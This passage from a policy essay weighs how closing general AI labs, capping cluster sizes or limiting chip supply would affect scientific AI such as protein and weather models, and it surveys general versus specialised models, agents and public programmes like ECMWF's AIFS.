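The effect on science of holding back general AI would depend heavily on when it happened. If governments had closed DeepMind in 2016, just after its victory at Go, predictions as good as AlphaFold 2's would probably not have arrived until the second half of the 2020s, going by AlQuraishi's estimates. That counterfactual is the best evidence that progress in narrow science is closely tied to general AI. A closure today would do less harm to protein prediction and weather forecasting, because universities and non-profits now have capable protein models and ECMWF has its own forecasting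 system. The immediate losses would be the newest company systems, such as WeatherNext 3, and DeepMind's current projects in genomics and fusion.

Much would also depend on what counted as a frontier laboratory. DeepMind would certainly count as one. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Microsoft's science group does not build general models, so a law aimed at particular projects could spare both. A government could also let scientific teams leave their parent companies before a closure, much as ByteDance is doing with its drug-discovery unit for commercial reasons.

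Closing general AI laboratories might even help narrow science recruit. The two compete for the same specialists, as the break-up of the AlphaFold team suggests. After a closure, some of these people would look for scientific work, but they would need employers who were hiring. Salaries would probably fall, so public institutes could match them more easily, but some people might leave for finance or other industries.

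The most serious loss would be in fields where nobody has yet shown that a breakthrough is possible. Public bodies have copied successful systems well, but they have a weaker record of backing large, risky projects first. That could change only if public funders accepted a much higher rate of failure.

### Limits on AI chips

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through security features built into AI chips. A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its licence. Regulators could even check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so

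distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

A chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres.

Restrictions on cluster size would affect some scientific projects much more than others. Suppose anyone could connect up to 1,000 chips without a licence. GraphCast used 32 and Pangu-Weather 192, and the OpenFold team trained its second preview on 256. Evo 2, with more than 2,000, would have needed a licence. So would public supercomputers such as JUWELS Booster, where FourCastNet trained on 3,072 chips. These machines serve many scientific fields, so a badly designed rule could restrict public science as well as the companies it was meant for. Aguirre also acknowledges that as chips get faster, a limit on computing speed would apply to ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single processors.

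Limiting the production or sale of chips would be more damaging. If the same buyers competed for fewer chips, rental prices would rise, and a university on a fixed grant would have to stop renting before Google did. A government could avoid this by reserving part of the supply for research. Chemists running DFT and weather centres running physical models would be less affected, because both can use ordinary processors.

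Chip limits also have a longer-term drawback that no reserve would prevent. Scientists benefit from chips that manufacturers designed for a much larger market. If demand from general AI collapsed, there might be a glut of cheap chips for a few years, followed by slower improvement. Chip limits therefore affect the wider supply that even an independent researcher such as Keisler depended on, and the loose view fits this measure worst.

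### General models as scientific tools

The argument so far is based on the assumption that narrow systems will remain the best scientific tools. If general models replace them, holding back general AI would directly hold back science, even if universities could build good successors to GraphCast.

In mathematics, general models have already largely taken over from specialised systems. In 2024 DeepMind needed two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later an advanced version of its general model Gemini reached gold-medal standard, with the help of some findings from AlphaProof, as Kohli reports. But mathematics suits language models unusually well, because mathematicians write their results as text and a computer can check many of the proofs.

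Comparisons in other sciences are less clear. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions that combine images of experimental evidence with details of the experiment. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, while four models with extra scientific training averaged 25.0 per cent, and the best of those four reached 29.0 per cent. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) likewise found that strong general models set a high standard of correctness, though an observatory can run specialised open models on its own computers and reproduce the results later. That study did not adapt the strongest general models to astronomy, so the comparison partly measures the quality of the starting models.

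*FrontierMat* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it tests the same model before and after specialised training. Training on materials science raised the score of a small version of Qwen, an open Chinese language model, from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent. This roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, which scored 53.7 per cent, within the margin of error. The specialised model still depended on a general one, but developers can already download Qwen, and a future cap would not take it away.

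The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that smaller specialised models "often outperform" much larger general ones in scientific work. It suggests that general models use much of their capacity for casual conversation and other material that scientists do not need. Such surveys probably overstate the advantage, because researchers who build a specialised model are more likely to publish when it performs better.

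All these studies compare language models with each other, not with narrow systems such as AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast. Answering a question about a crystal is a different task from calculating its energy. *SciDesignBench* (2026) comes closer to the work of narrow systems. In its 520 tasks across 14 fields, a model must produce a design with specified properties. Seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were far from mastering the benchmark. Their answers were usually in the correct format but scientifically wrong. Newer models have since replaced the best of the seven, so this result may be out of date.

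Broad training can also help models that are not general language models. Stanford HAI reports that GPhyT, a university model trained on many kinds of physics simulation, performed up to 29 times better than specialised models. Like Aurora, GPhyT is general only within one area of science, and selective advancement could allow such models.

### Agents that use narrow systems

General models may use narrow systems more often than they replace them. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, and it can plan a task in steps and check its own work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that the software around the model also lets it call specialised AI systems, for uses including protein design, materials design and weather forecasting. Stanford HAI describes a working example from Johns Hopkins University, ChatGPT Material Explorer, which combines a language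 model with graph neural networks that predict the properties of materials.

It makes sense to divide the work between general and narrow models. A language model can read a thousand papers and choose which protein to examine, but it doesn't have to work out the positions of the atoms, because AlphaFold can do that in minutes. DeepMind's researchers also suggest that connecting agents to models trained on basic scientific data could help them produce ideas that are both original and sound. Better general models could therefore increase demand for narrow ones.

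General-purpose models may already contribute scientific ideas of their own. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own first. At Stanford, Gary Peltz chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did.

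Both cases are impressive, but DeepMind selected them to illustrate its own product. The liver comparison also involved only five drugs. If they had been split at random into groups of three and two, both successful drugs would have landed in the larger group three times in ten. The Penadés case is stronger because the correct answer was so specific, but it shows how quickly an agent can reach a known result, not how often its new ideas are right.

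Ideas are only part of the work. DeepMind's own researchers say that agents have made hypotheses abundant while testing remains slow, and that for much of science "the lab sets the pace". A standard formula from computing shows how much this matters. If AI can speed up a share p of a project by a factor of s, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose that reading, planning and analysis take 40 per cent of a project and AI makes them ten times faster. The whole project becomes about 1.6 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 1.7. If a better laboratory also halved the time spent on experiments, which take the other 60 per cent, the project would become about 2.9 times faster.

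Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument in Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. The formula doesn't account for an agent reducing the number of experiments by picking better candidates. Others expect general agents to do more for health than any narrow system could, because they could also work on the factories, trials and distribution that a new treatment needs. Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for some cures without general AI and calls this "a real cost".

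For universities, the largest benefit of general models may be in programming. Academic groups lost ground to DeepMind partly because they had few research engineers. Agents can now take a plain description and write much of the software a scientist needs in minutes. DeepMind's Matej Balog says researchers "can suddenly do things they couldn't do at all before". General AI could narrow the gap between universities and companies.

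Whether universities kept that help would depend on the policy. A cap on future training would leave them with today's models. Closing the laboratories would presumably take the best models offline, because they run on the companies' computers. Scientists would still have open models. In *FrontierMat*, the best unadapted open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 47.6 per cent, six points below GPT-6 Astra. Judging by that test alone, losing the closed models would set materials scientists back only modestly.

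### What public programmes have delivered

Public money could replace more of what the companies provide, but the programmes' results vary greatly. ECMWF has the best record. In 2023, its member states approved a four-year machine-learning project. One of the main targets was an operational ensemble within two years, which ECMWF achieved in July 2025. The learned ensemble also outperforms ECMWF's physical model on several key measures for forecasts some weeks ahead, when the weather is much harder to predict. To encourage others to work on such forecasts, ECMWF set up an open competition, and 33 teams from 14 countries had entered 55 models by its start.

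ECMWF released the first operational version of AIFS with its data, so anyone can run it without a supercomputer. Under Destination Earth, a European Union programme, ECMWF is now developing learned models of the ocean, waves, sea ice, land surface and rivers. It has not yet decided whether to train them separately or together.

ECMWF's AIFS is good evidence that a publicly funded organisation can take the place of a general AI developer, at least once the method is known. ECMWF still relied on outside chips and methods, and the design of AIFS started from Keisler's model and GraphCast.

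Shared public computers can also support leading work when a skilled team has access to them. Perlmutter and JUWELS Booster ran FourCastNet, and Summit ran the record simulation with Deep Potential. The United States has since started the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models. Aguirre calls it a good step and wants it expanded, along with a national project on AI for science run by the Department of Energy, the NSF and the National Institutes of Health. Computing time alone would not have been enough for ECMWF in 2022, because it mainly lacked people.

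The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, is more ambitious. It is meant to link the experimental facilities of the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and the AI industry. If it works, it could ease the shortage of laboratory testing that limits what agents can achieve. But in July 2026 DeepMind still described the mission's work in the future tense, and plans are not evidence that a public programme can produce another AlphaFold. The NSF has also put $100 million into a national network of automated laboratories, which would help scientists with or without better general models.

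The Genesis Mission would be a weak safeguard for narrow science if general AI were held back, because AI companies are among its partners. DeepMind, which has an obvious interest, recommends it as a model for giving scientists wider access to agents. ECMWF instead built its own weather forecasting system, AIFS, and shared the code. Its forecasts would continue even if all of those companies closed.
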